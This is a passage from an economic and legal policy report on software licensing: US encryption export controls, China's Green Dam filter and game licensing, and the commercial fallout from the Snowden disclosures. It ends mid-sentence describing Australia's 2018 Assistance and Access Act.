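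Convenience mattered more than quality because most people use encryption only if it is built into a program they already have, such as a browser or an email program. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. Ordinary office workers abroad therefore mostly got whatever encryption American companies were allowed to export, though a determined foreigner could get strong encryption.

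By the end of the decade, some foreign companies had benefited from the controls. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. According to the 1998 report to the president, it had half of the European internet-banking market within four years, and enough American customers to justify an office in the United States. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so the sales American companies lost were worth far more than the encryption itself. Brokat is the best example of a rival gaining from another country's restrictions, but Hoffman and colleagues did not try to count how many companies had done as well.

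Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey with help from readers of Bruce Schneier's security blog. They found 865 products, of which 546 were foreign. The foreign count was lower than in 1999, but the actual number of foreign products had not necessarily fallen, because both surveys were incomplete and gave only minimum counts. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list. Schneier and colleagues concluded that a law requiring backdoors would mostly affect innocent people, because a careful criminal could easily switch to a foreign product.

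### Forecasts of lost sales

In December 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large companies including IBM and AT&T, forecast that in 2000 the controls could put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion in sales of encryption products and $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them. The $60 billion was 30 per cent of all the computer system sales that the group expected American companies to make that year. Press reports described this revenue "exposure" as a loss of $60 billion.

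The National Research Council's committee, whose members included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, was much more cautious. It thought the market affected by the controls could be worth from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The lower figure was roughly the annual sales of products bought only for security. Losses would have been some fraction of the affected market. The Software Publishers Association had cited a count of known losses that came to $160 million for 1993.

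The gap comes mostly from different definitions of a lost sale. Suppose an American company sells an office program for $300, of which the encryption is worth $3, and a foreign buyer rejects it because the encryption is weak. The company has lost $300, but someone measuring the market for encryption would count $3. For an integrated program, the larger figure is the better measure of the company's loss, provided that the buyer rejected it because of the encryption. The committee pointed out that a buyer's reason is hard to establish. A buyer who turns down an American bid may have disliked the price, and there is no record of buyers who never invited one.

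The industry's forecast would have come true only if a large share of foreign buyers had rejected whole computer systems over one feature, when there were hardly any foreign equivalents to buy instead. Actual losses in the mid-1990s were therefore probably much closer to the bottom of the range. But they would have risen as companies like Brokat appeared, and the committee feared that customers who had built their operations on foreign software would not switch back.

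Later estimates left the cost of the policy uncertain. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put it at $35 billion or more over five years (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). The same study gave an upper figure of $96 billion, or $140 billion with a key escrow system (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* warned against treating lost sales as the cost to the economy. Programmers who would have worked on a lost export usually find other work, so the country loses less than the company does. The forecast for 2000 was never properly tested because the government relaxed the controls in January of that year.

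### What officials said the controls achieved

Supporters of the controls told the committee that businesses abroad still made little use of encryption and that much of the foreign traffic the United States intercepted was unencrypted. They said American products dominated the world market, so restricting them was bound to slow the spread of encryption everywhere. The FBI thought the controls might well have slowed its spread inside the United States too.

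The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, but it could not say by how much. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could buy any strength they wanted, so part of the reason for its low use must be that people did not yet care about it. The comparison is imperfect because the controls had also weakened the products sold to Americans. The committee was more definite that the controls did not affect major powers, which designed their own ciphers.

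The controls probably gave the intelligence agencies an advantage of several years over foreign businesses and less capable governments, but very little over their strongest opponents. Because a few American companies supplied most of the world's software, officials needed only to examine what those companies wanted to ship, without monitoring anyone's computer. This worked only as long as customers had no good alternative, and the controls gave foreign companies a reason to provide one.

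### Prosecution and free speech

The government could do little to contain a program once its author had given it away. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence. In January 1996 they dropped the case without charging him or explaining why. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed the copies they already had.

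In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported without a licence. When Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked about a diskette containing the same programs, they ruled that it was a defence article and needed a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and discuss it at open meetings. He sued in February 1995, arguing that requiring a licence for this was a prior restraint (a rule that people must get the government's permission before speaking). In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled in Bernstein's favour, partly because licensing officials had so much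 discretion and no firm deadlines. The court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In 1998 a judge ruled against him, reasoning that code was mainly a way of making a machine do something. In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said the government might still regulate what code does if it had a strong enough interest in doing so, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules.

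Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the government may license software. An American authority that had to approve all code before publication would still face the same objection, on a much larger scale. Rules about sales or hardware are less open to that objection.

### Relaxation from 1996 to 2000

The government relaxed its controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans for adding key recovery. They could export products that already had key recovery at any strength. The government was using export licences to get the escrow system that buyers had refused. Many businesses wanted spare keys in case they lost their own, but they objected to the government deciding who could hold them.

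The 56-bit limit was soon out of date too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000. That September the government stopped requiring key recovery plans for 56-bit products. According to Singleton's *Encryption Policy for the 21st Century*, it also allowed stronger products for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and for insurers and some other industries in 42 countries.

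The United States also tried to get competing countries to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 mostly industrial countries coordinated their export controls, to restrict mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. Each member applied the agreement through its own laws, and opinion elsewhere was turning against such controls. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found strong controls on the domestic use of encryption in only a few countries, most of them with poor human rights records. In June 1999 the German government announced that it would encourage the use of strong encryption.

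In 1999 a U.S. Senate committee considered a bill that would have freed exports of strong encryption wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Neither it nor a similar House bill became law, but the administration announced new rules that September and published them on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export mass-market products of any strength after a single review. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the government kept the review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The Bureau explained the new rules by saying that the market had grown and changed. The government had also said that it wanted to protect privacy and electronic commerce, and it was concerned about lawsuits and foreign competitors. The Bureau,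 since renamed, now administers the controls on AI chips.

The police had warned that strong encryption would end useful wiretapping. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 authorised wiretaps officially counted for 2010, and that none failed because of it. Investigators could often get the information from a computer at one end, before encryption or after decryption. But these figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps, and the dispute over access has since returned in several countries.

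### Flaws left by export-grade encryption

Web servers everywhere had to support weak encryption as well as strong to communicate with the weakened browsers that American companies sold abroad. Many still supported weak encryption long after the law had stopped requiring it in exported software. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks (FREAK, Logjam and DROWN) that used this leftover support to read or alter traffic between modern computers, even when both supported strong encryption.

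FREAK initially affected more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates. Its discoverers demonstrated it on the NSA's public website, using a key they had found with about $100 of rented computing. Logjam affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. DROWN affected a third of all servers offering secure connections, although it also depended on an obsolete protocol that administrators should have switched off years before.

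No one has shown that criminals used these attacks on a large scale, and the estimates of lost sales did not account for them. The export rules were also not the only cause, since software makers had 15 years to remove the old code. But a licensing authority that makes companies weaken their products cannot recall the weak versions after it drops the requirement, and other people's machines may keep supporting those versions for as long as anyone might still be using them.

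## China's mandatory filter and its licences for video games

China does roughly the opposite of the American encryption controls, which licensed exports but left people at home free to run anything. Its officials decide which games, phone apps and AI services companies may offer inside the country, but leave Chinese companies mostly free to sell abroad. In 2009 the government went further and tried to put a filter it had chosen on every new personal computer.

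### The Green Dam order

The *Notice Concerning the Computer Pre-Installation of Green Internet Filter Software* (2009), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) on 19 May, required every computer made or sold in China after 1 July to come with a program called Green Dam, either on its hard disk or on a disc in the box. The stated aim was to protect children from harmful material online. The government had bought a year's rights to the program, so users would not have to pay for it. Manufacturers had to report their sales to the ministry every month. The notice set no fines and said only that the ministry would order offenders to correct the violation.

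Wolchok, Yao and Halderman of the University of Michigan reverse-engineered the program and found three filters (*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, 2009). One compared web addresses with lists of banned and permitted sites. Another looked for pictures with large areas of skin colour, except close-ups of faces. The third scanned what people typed into other programs and closed any program in which it found a forbidden phrase, such as a reference to the outlawed religious movement Falun Gong.

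OpenNet Initiative researchers also tested the software for *China's Green Dam*, and knew of no comparable requirement in any other country. They saw it shut down Notepad, a simple text editor, while they were typing. It could also close the browser after a single keystroke. If someone had visited a banned site whose address began with "e", typing "e" made the browser suggest that address, and Green Dam reacted to the suggestion. It was much worse at its official task. The only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article. After one update it stopped blocking the pornographic sites they tried but still blocked political and religious ones, which they took to be a mistake.

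Green Dam kept a record of every site a user visited, and clearing the browser's history did not erase it. The OpenNet researchers saw no sign that the program sent this record anywhere, but Jinhui, the program's developer, could have made it do so with an update.

The program also made computers less secure. In less than 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that any website could take control of a visitor's computer. Green Dam set aside a fixed amount of memory for each web address without checking that the address would fit, so an overlong one could overwrite part of the program. Another flaw would have let Jinhui, or anyone impersonating its update server, install other software on a user's computer. Jinhui repaired the first flaw within days, but the researchers found a similar one in just over an hour. They also concluded that Jinhui had copied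 several of its blacklists from an American filter called CyberSitter. Any program can have flaws, but a mandatory one puts them on every new computer in the country.

### Protests and retreat

The American trade representative, Ron Kirk, and the commerce secretary, Gary Locke, wrote to two Chinese ministers on 24 June, a week before the deadline. They questioned whether China had met its duty to notify the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Kirk called the rule "a serious barrier to trade" (USTR, 2009). CCIA (2009), an American association of computer and internet companies, argued that the rule could break WTO commitments. Scientific American's *Flood of objections to China's Internet policing holds back Green Dam software* reports that computer makers also feared they might be liable if the government used the program to invade their customers' privacy.

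On 30 June the ministry postponed the order. Its spokesman said companies had complained of a heavy workload and short notice, according to *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*, from the CECC, an American congressional commission. On 13 August the minister, Li Yizhong, dropped the requirement for ordinary buyers but kept it for schools, internet cafés and other public places. The Mail & Guardian's *China drops Green Dam web-filtering system* (2009) reports that he blamed poorly written regulations for "a misunderstanding", although the notice had said "all computers".

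American diplomats attributed the reversal to anger among companies and the public and to objections from foreign governments, in a message to Washington published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). Acer and Lenovo had already complied, and Apple had received a waiver because the filter reportedly did not work with its operating system. A Dell manager thought the policy might return within six months, but the general mandate never returned.

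The order never took full effect, so it is weak evidence of what mandatory software costs an industry, but it is better evidence about enforcement. Two large manufacturers complied within weeks even though the order had no real penalties, so the government could easily have got manufacturers to install the filter on new computers. Keeping it installed would have been harder, because anyone with the administrator's password could remove it and the notice did not forbid that. The program the ministry gave up was exceptionally bad and had been introduced in a hurry, and a better filter announced a year ahead might have survived the protests.

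### How a game gets its licence

China's approval system for video games is a long-standing software licensing regime. Every game needs an approval number from the National Press and Publication Administration before a company may publish it in China. Until 2018, the press regulator shared supervision of online games with the Ministry of Culture, according to *万流归海 新章重塑*, a commentary by Chinese lawyers (许, 何 and colleagues, 2023).

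JETRO's *中国のゲームに関する市場調査* (2026), a market survey by Japan's trade-promotion agency, lists what a publisher must submit for a foreign game. The application includes the whole script in Chinese, a list of forbidden words, at least ten screenshots, a video, and an explanation of how the game keeps children from playing too much. The publisher also supplies accounts so that examiners can play the game and test its limits on children's play. A provincial office checks the papers, then sends them to the national regulator. The official time limit is 80 working days, or about four months. In April 2021 the regulator introduced a scoring system for its reviews, according to PocketGamer.biz.

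The list does not include the game's source code. Examiners read the story, look at the pictures and play the game, much as film censors watch a film. They therefore judge what players are likely to see, without trying to predict everything the program could do. This also keeps the work manageable. The regulator approved 1,416 games in 2024, 110 of them foreign, whereas programmers on GitHub now merge that many changes in about 35 seconds.

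Enforcement falls mainly on sellers. Apple has removed unlicensed games from its Chinese app store (SiliconANGLE, 2022). *Over 14,000 Chinese Game-Related Companies Ceased Operation in the Last Five Months* (Ge, 2022) describes a small studio that sold a romance game from its own website without a licence. The authorities fined the studio in December 2021, a year after a similar fine, and the download link disappeared.

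Licensing controls what companies sell in China far better than what people play there, and it requires no inspection of anyone's machine. Many people in China buy games from the international version of Steam, an American online shop for PC games, which sells thousands of titles without Chinese licences. In Steam's surveys, simplified Chinese has rivalled English as its users' most common language. The authorities have mostly tolerated these purchases, and PCs in China run unlicensed games just as they run licensed ones.

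### The freezes of 2018 and 2021 to 2022

Companies can plan around a four-month wait, but the regulator has twice stopped issuing licences without saying when it would resume. The first freeze began in March 2018, after the government reorganised its departments, and ended that December. The regulator then approved only about a tenth of the waiting games in two months, leaving a backlog of some 5,000, according to Caixin Global's *5,000 Online Games Await Government Approval After Freeze* (2019). Market sources expected games submitted in early 2019 not to reach the public until 2020. Like the American companies that applied for encryption licences, Chinese publishers waited much longer than the official period.

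The second freeze followed the approvals of July 2021 and lasted until April 2022, again without an official explanation. Recovery was slow. The regulator approved 45 games in April, 60 in June and 67 in July, according to *7 月游戏版号正常发放，游戏行业困境反转可期* (2022), a Chinese stockbroker's note. Tencent, the country's biggest games company, waited until November for its first major licence in 18 months, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022). Foreign games were excluded longest. Statista reports that their exclusion lasted nearly 18 months and ended when 44 titles were approved at the end of 2022.

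Revenue suffered less than these gaps might suggest, because games that already had licences stayed on sale. According to JETRO, the market grew by 23 per cent in 2017 but by only 5.3 per cent in 2018, the year of the first freeze. It grew by 6.4 per cent in 2021 and shrank by 10.3 per cent in 2022, to 265.9 billion yuan, before passing its old peak in 2023. In *游戏行业深度复盘与展望*, the stock analysts 张 and 夏 (2023) link these slowdowns to the freezes, since companies could no longer predict when a new game would come out. But in 2021 the government also limited children to three hours of online games a week, and JETRO's previous survey, *中国のゲームに関する市場調査* (2023), named the wider economy as one cause of the fall in 2022. The revenue figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

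Uncertainty about what the regulator will do next also has an economic cost. On 22 December 2023 the regulator published a draft rule that would have banned rewards for daily logins and limited how much players could add to their accounts. Shares in NetEase, China's second-largest games company, fell 25 per cent in Hong Kong that day, and Tencent's fell 12 per cent. According to Fortune (2023), games companies lost tens of billions of dollars in market value. The regulator approved 105 games the following Monday. The draft disappeared from its website in January and never took effect.

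### The 14,000 closed companies

News reports often say that the second freeze closed 14,000 game studios. If that were true, it would be the best evidence in this field that licensing destroys a software industry.

The figure comes from Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese company records. At the end of 2021, the state-run newspaper Securities Daily used its data to report that about 14,000 firms had deregistered since July. South China Morning Post's *China gaming crackdown* repeated the number and said it covered "small studios and gaming-related firms", including merchandising, advertising and publishing companies. GamesIndustry.biz's *Around 14,000 studios in China shut down amid ongoing licensing freeze* later described them all as development studios, and SiliconANGLE mistakenly reported up to 140,000 closures.

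Tianyancha's category included any company with the word "game" in its name, brands or description, according to Ye (2020) in *China's gaming sector rebounds after regulatory hit*. There were 260,000 of these in the middle of 2020, so the 14,000 closures were about 5 per cent of them. Far fewer companies release games. In 2020, a year without a freeze, 690 companies shared all 1,405 licences for new games, according to *20 年出海收入同比增 33%，大厂新游上线表现优异* (2021), another stockbroker's report. Some studios develop games without operating them, and others fail before they get a licence, but it is very unlikely that thousands of the closed firms were waiting for one.

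Closures do not follow the freezes closely either. According to the same newspaper report, 18,000 companies closed in 2020, or 1,500 a month, and the rate rose to 2,800 a month during the second freeze. But state television counted 28,000 closures in 2018 and 2019 together, fewer than 1,200 a month, although those years included the first freeze and its backlog. If both counts used the same definition, companies closed faster in 2020, when regulators were issuing licences and revenue rose by a fifth. Many firms had registered during that boom (22,000 in its first six months), and closures usually rise after a surge in openings.

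Qichacha, a rival database, has very different figures. It counted only 572 new mobile-game companies in 2020 and 464 in 2021, according to *The Number of Newly Registered Chinese Mobile Game Companies Fell by 19%* (Li, 2022). It had counted 1,282 in 2019, so the steepest drop came in 2020, a year without a freeze. The second freeze probably closed some small studios, since they could not live on revenue from older games as Tencent could, and companies including ByteDance reportedly laid off staff in their games divisions. But nobody has published a count of studios that closed because they could not get a licence.

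### Registering apps and AI services

China regulates ordinary phone apps less strictly than games. Since 2023 the ministry that ordered Green Dam has required anyone offering an app in mainland China to register it. The owner gives the ministry proof of identity, the app's name and a fingerprint of the certificate used to sign it, so officials can match a program on a phone to a legally responsible person. The ministry does not examine the code. App stores and phone makers must not distribute unregistered apps, and owners of existing apps had until the end of March 2024 to comply.

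Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI (chatbots and similar systems that produce text, images or other content) have had to assess the safety of any service that could influence public opinion and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard of February 2024 describes the assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The system must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

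The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. That is few enough to check, and the test avoids the problem that Rice's theorem raises because it tolerates a known rate of error. The rules exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can train a model and sell it abroad or use it in its own offices without filing.

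### What blocking foreign services cost

The best measurements of harm concern the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites and services in China. In October 2005 it blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China for about a year. The economists Michael Zhang and Feng Zhu reported in the *American Economic Review* in 2011 that contributions from people in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere, who could still edit the encyclopedia, fell by 42.8 per cent on average after the block. They concluded that people contribute less when fewer others will read the result. The same could happen to programmers who share free software, though Zhang and Zhu studied only unpaid writers.

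A 2020 study by Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang in the *Strategic Management Journal* compared the patents of inventors in mainland China with those of similar inventors in nearby places that still had access to Google, before and after the authorities blocked most of its remaining services in 2014. After the block, mainland inventors drew less on knowledge far from their own specialities, and their patents lost economic value. The effect was weaker for inventors with many collaborators and stronger in fields close to basic science. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, which is hard to check. Some mainland inventors could still reach Google through the firewall, which would make the measured effect too small.

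Investors also seem to have been worse off after Google moved its Chinese search service out of the mainland in 2010, following a dispute over censorship. In the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021, Yongxin Xu and two colleagues reported that companies whose names people had searched for most on Google became 19 per cent more prone to sudden collapses in their share price. They argued that investors had become slower to find bad news. The result concerns stock prices and is not direct evidence of how well the companies made their products.

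All three studies are about losing access to information. Licensing games does not cut off that access, and a country could license software while leaving foreign websites open. The studies therefore support the claim that cutting an industry off from the rest of the world hurts it, but they do not show that licensing does.

### Why Chinese software sells abroad

Chinese games have sold very well abroad. Overseas sales came to $15.45 billion in 2020, a third more than the year before, and JETRO's survey cites a report of 13 per cent growth in 2024. Diandian Interactive released the mobile game *Whiteout Survival* abroad in 2023, and the company's revenue reached about 15 billion yuan the next year. TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, announced in 2021 that it had a billion monthly users. In January 2025 a chatbot from China's DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American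 store.

Most of the rules do not apply to exports. A game sold only in Europe does not need a Chinese licence, and TikTok is not available in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app called Douyin. The success of these products is therefore weak evidence about the effects of licensing. Licensing may even have encouraged some exports. During the second freeze, Tencent set up another studio in Singapore to develop new games. Its staff there had previously worked only on existing ones. The critics are right that developers can leave, but in this case China lost jobs while Tencent kept the profits.

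Protection from foreign competitors probably helped Chinese companies at home. Every foreign game needs a Chinese publisher, so Tencent and NetEase earn money even from foreign hits, and foreign titles received fewer than one licence in twelve in 2024. ACM Queue cites Patrick Chovanec, then a professor at Tsinghua University, who argued that blocking Google, Facebook and Twitter gave their Chinese rivals an advantage. Protection cannot directly explain Chinese companies' sales in countries where they compete with everyone, though it may have paid for developing products that later sold there. Nobody has been able to separate the effect of protection from that of the companies' skill.

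Foreign governments have also banned or restricted some Chinese software. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly clash on the border, citing the security of its citizens' data. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, which gives these governments a reason to distrust Chinese software. The American escrow schemes gave foreign buyers a similar reason for distrust in the 1990s, and China has since raised similar suspicions about American chips. DeepSeek partly avoided the problem by publishing its models' trained parameters, so anyone can run them on their own computers without sending data to China.

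Publishers will prepare a Chinese script, find a local partner and wait four months or more partly because the Chinese market is so large. In 2024 it had 674 million players and was worth 325.8 billion yuan, or about $45 billion. If a country with five million players imposed the same requirements, many publishers would not release their games there, and a local studio would have too few customers at home to survive a nine-month freeze.

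## Lost sales after the Snowden disclosures and Australia's encryption law

Companies and governments around the world relied on American online services when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the NSA in June 2013. Through a programme called PRISM, the agency obtained foreigners' emails, chats and files from nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and American law did not require a separate warrant for each person. Bekker (2013) noted that people disagreed about whether the companies had cooperated freely or only as the law required. Later documents described Bullrun, a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. They also showed that the NSA had intercepted Cisco routers on their way to customers and added surveillance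 tools. Foreign buyers therefore had reason to suspect even American companies that had never agreed to help.

### Forecasts of lost cloud revenue

Analysts worried most about cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing in a provider's data centres. *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013) forecast that American providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. Castro worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours policies to help the technology industry. He took a forecast of cloud spending outside the United States and reduced the American share of it.

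| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending outside the US | 75.9 | 84.8 | 113.9 | 274.6 |
| American share without the disclosures | 85% | 80% | 75% | |
| American share, low estimate of harm | 80% | 73% | 65% | |
| Loss, low estimate | 3.8 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 21.5 |
| American share, high estimate of harm | 80% | 70% | 55% | |
| Loss, high estimate | 3.8 | 8.5 | 22.8 | 35.0 |

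In the high estimate, American providers would have lost more than a quarter of their foreign sales by 2016. Castro based the lower shares on a survey of its members that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, carried out within weeks of the first disclosures. Ten per cent of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 per cent said they were less likely to use one. Castro concluded that American companies might lose 10 to 20 per cent of the foreign market, but admitted that the data were thin. The survey counted people rather than spending, and someone who cancelled one project may have kept several others.

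The market research firm Forrester estimated that the loss could reach $180 billion. Its *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* started with Castro's $35 billion and added $10 billion for American companies that would avoid American providers in their foreign business. It added another $35 billion for cloud providers outside the United States, on the assumption that customers would realise other governments spied too, and about $100 billion for other hosting and outsourcing companies there. Non-American companies would therefore have borne three-quarters of the total. Forrester's analyst called this scenario "probably unrealistic", because most customers would find it too costly or complicated to leave. Henderson (2015), in *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad*, nevertheless described the $180 billion as a forecast of what American cloud providers could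 lose.

Forrester then surveyed more than 3,000 businesses in the middle of 2014 and found that 26 per cent of those outside the United States had stopped or reduced their spending on internet services from American firms. About a third of these, or one in eleven of the businesses outside the United States, seem to have blamed surveillance. Others wanted to support local companies or had to keep their data in their own country. Ferrara (2015), in *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates*, put the lost revenue at $47 billion for 2014 to 2016. Cloud services accounted for only about $500 million of that, roughly a fortieth of Castro's low estimate. Most of the rest was traditional outsourcing, in which a supplier runs a client's computer systems.

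Customers had turned to encryption to protect themselves without leaving American providers. According to Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, more than 90 per cent of those surveyed said the disclosures had led to more use of encryption. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, an American provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for storage, but less well when the provider has to process the data.

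Two months after Forrester cut its forecast, Castro and McQuinn (2015) wrote in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, since they now affected the whole technology industry. They gave no new total, and Castro told Fortune (2015) that they could not set an upper limit because there was no end in sight to the losses. Their evidence was a list of companies that had lost business, which shows that losses occurred but not how large they were overall.

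### What American providers went on to earn

Amazon, the largest cloud provider, had cloud revenue of $3.1 billion in 2013 and $12.2 billion in 2016. Its cloud revenue for 2014 to 2016 came to nearly $25 billion, about 50 times the loss Forrester estimated for all American cloud services over those years.

European cloud providers' share of the European market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and then stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their share should have risen if many European customers had stopped trusting American providers. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent of it. The same three companies took 67 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026,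 according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, and Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion* (2026) reported that the world market had grown by 43 per cent in a year.

These figures rule out a mass departure, but they could hide smaller losses. Synergy's European series starts in 2017, so it misses the years just after the disclosures. American companies might also have grown faster if foreigners had trusted them more. The German article *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) makes a similar point about the present boom: AI spending is so large, and so concentrated in the United States, that it could hide a shift among European customers. Most American suppliers also don't publish separate European figures for storage.

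Cloud computing also favours very large companies. Synergy's John Dinsdale estimates that American providers invest about €10 billion a quarter in Europe, and says no European company has come close to matching their scale. The critics' argument depends on customers having somewhere else to go, but many customers of American cloud services could replace the file storage but not the full range of services they used.

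### Contracts and markets that American companies lost

The clearest losses involved governments. According to Castro and McQuinn, the German government dropped Verizon as an internet supplier to several departments, and Boeing lost a Brazilian fighter jet contract to Sweden's Saab because of anger over the NSA. Cisco had 60 products on the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none in 2014. Its chief executive told investors that the disclosures were a factor in its falling Chinese sales.

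China had other reasons to stop buying American equipment. It was already encouraging state banks to replace IBM, Oracle and EMC, and the United States had restricted Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, over fears of backdoors. The disclosures gave Chinese officials a good argument for a policy they wanted anyway. They have since accused the chipmaker Nvidia of building backdoors into its products.

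Some of the commercial examples are weaker. Castro and McQuinn mention that Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, lost $124 million in the quarter after the disclosures, but its revenue grew by more than a third over the same period and it had just bought another company for about $2.5 billion. ServInt, a small American web host, is a better example, because foreign customers fell from 60 per cent of its business to nearly 30 per cent. Foreign companies used the disclosures in their advertising, as rivals had used American key escrow in the 1990s. F-Secure, a Finnish company that promised never to share customers' files with governments, signed up a million users for its online storage in nine months.

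Several governments also passed data-localisation rules, which require companies to keep some data inside the country. Russia passed such a law for its citizens' personal data in 2014 and blocked LinkedIn two years later for ignoring it. American companies often kept their customers by building local data centres, as Amazon did in Germany, so their cost was construction more than lost sales. Castro and McQuinn argue that customers eventually pay for this construction through higher prices, and that such rules harm the countries that adopt them by protecting local firms from competition. France put €150 million into two domestic cloud companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt, but neither became a serious competitor, and the telephone company Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020.

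### European rulings on data transfers

European courts went further than most European customers. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. In October 2015 the EU's highest court invalidated Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which more than 4,000 companies transferred personal data to the United States. The court objected that American authorities had general access to the content of people's communications and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy. In July 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, for similar reasons.

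Companies could still use standard contracts for data transfers, but after 2020 they had to check whether the receiving country's law undermined those contracts. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the United States. A third agreement took effect that July, before Meta had to comply. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to this agreement by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

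Castro and McQuinn had warned that losing Safe Harbour would cut Europeans off from many major internet services. That did not happen, because companies changed their contracts and governments negotiated replacement agreements. The rulings probably raised legal costs more than they reduced sales, though nobody has produced a reliable total. They also created a risk for companies that had never lost a customer, since a court could forbid a service its users were happy with.

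### Changes in what people searched for

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured how the disclosures affected ordinary internet users by comparing Google searches for 282 terms before and after June 2013, in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Raters had scored how likely each term seemed to embarrass the person searching or get them into trouble with the US government. Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 4 per cent. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. Using many terms makes it less likely that one news story explains the result, but Google publishes only an index of each term's popularity, not the number of searches.

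Jonathon Penney's 2016 study found a larger effect on a narrower subject, using monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent after the disclosures, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. News about terrorism also changed during those months, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison across 282 search terms.

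Both studies support Bostrom's expectation that people who know they are being watched become more guarded. But the people who avoided some searches still used Google, so the company lost little business. Neither study measured whether programmers avoided risky projects, which would be closer to the harm critics of software licensing predict.

### Australia's Assistance and Access Act

In December 2018 Australia's parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act, which gave police and intelligence agencies three ways to get help from technology companies. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already give, such as decrypting data it holds the key to. A technical capability notice compels it to build a new way to help. Companies that disobey a notice can be fined about A$10 million, and people who reveal a request or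 notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

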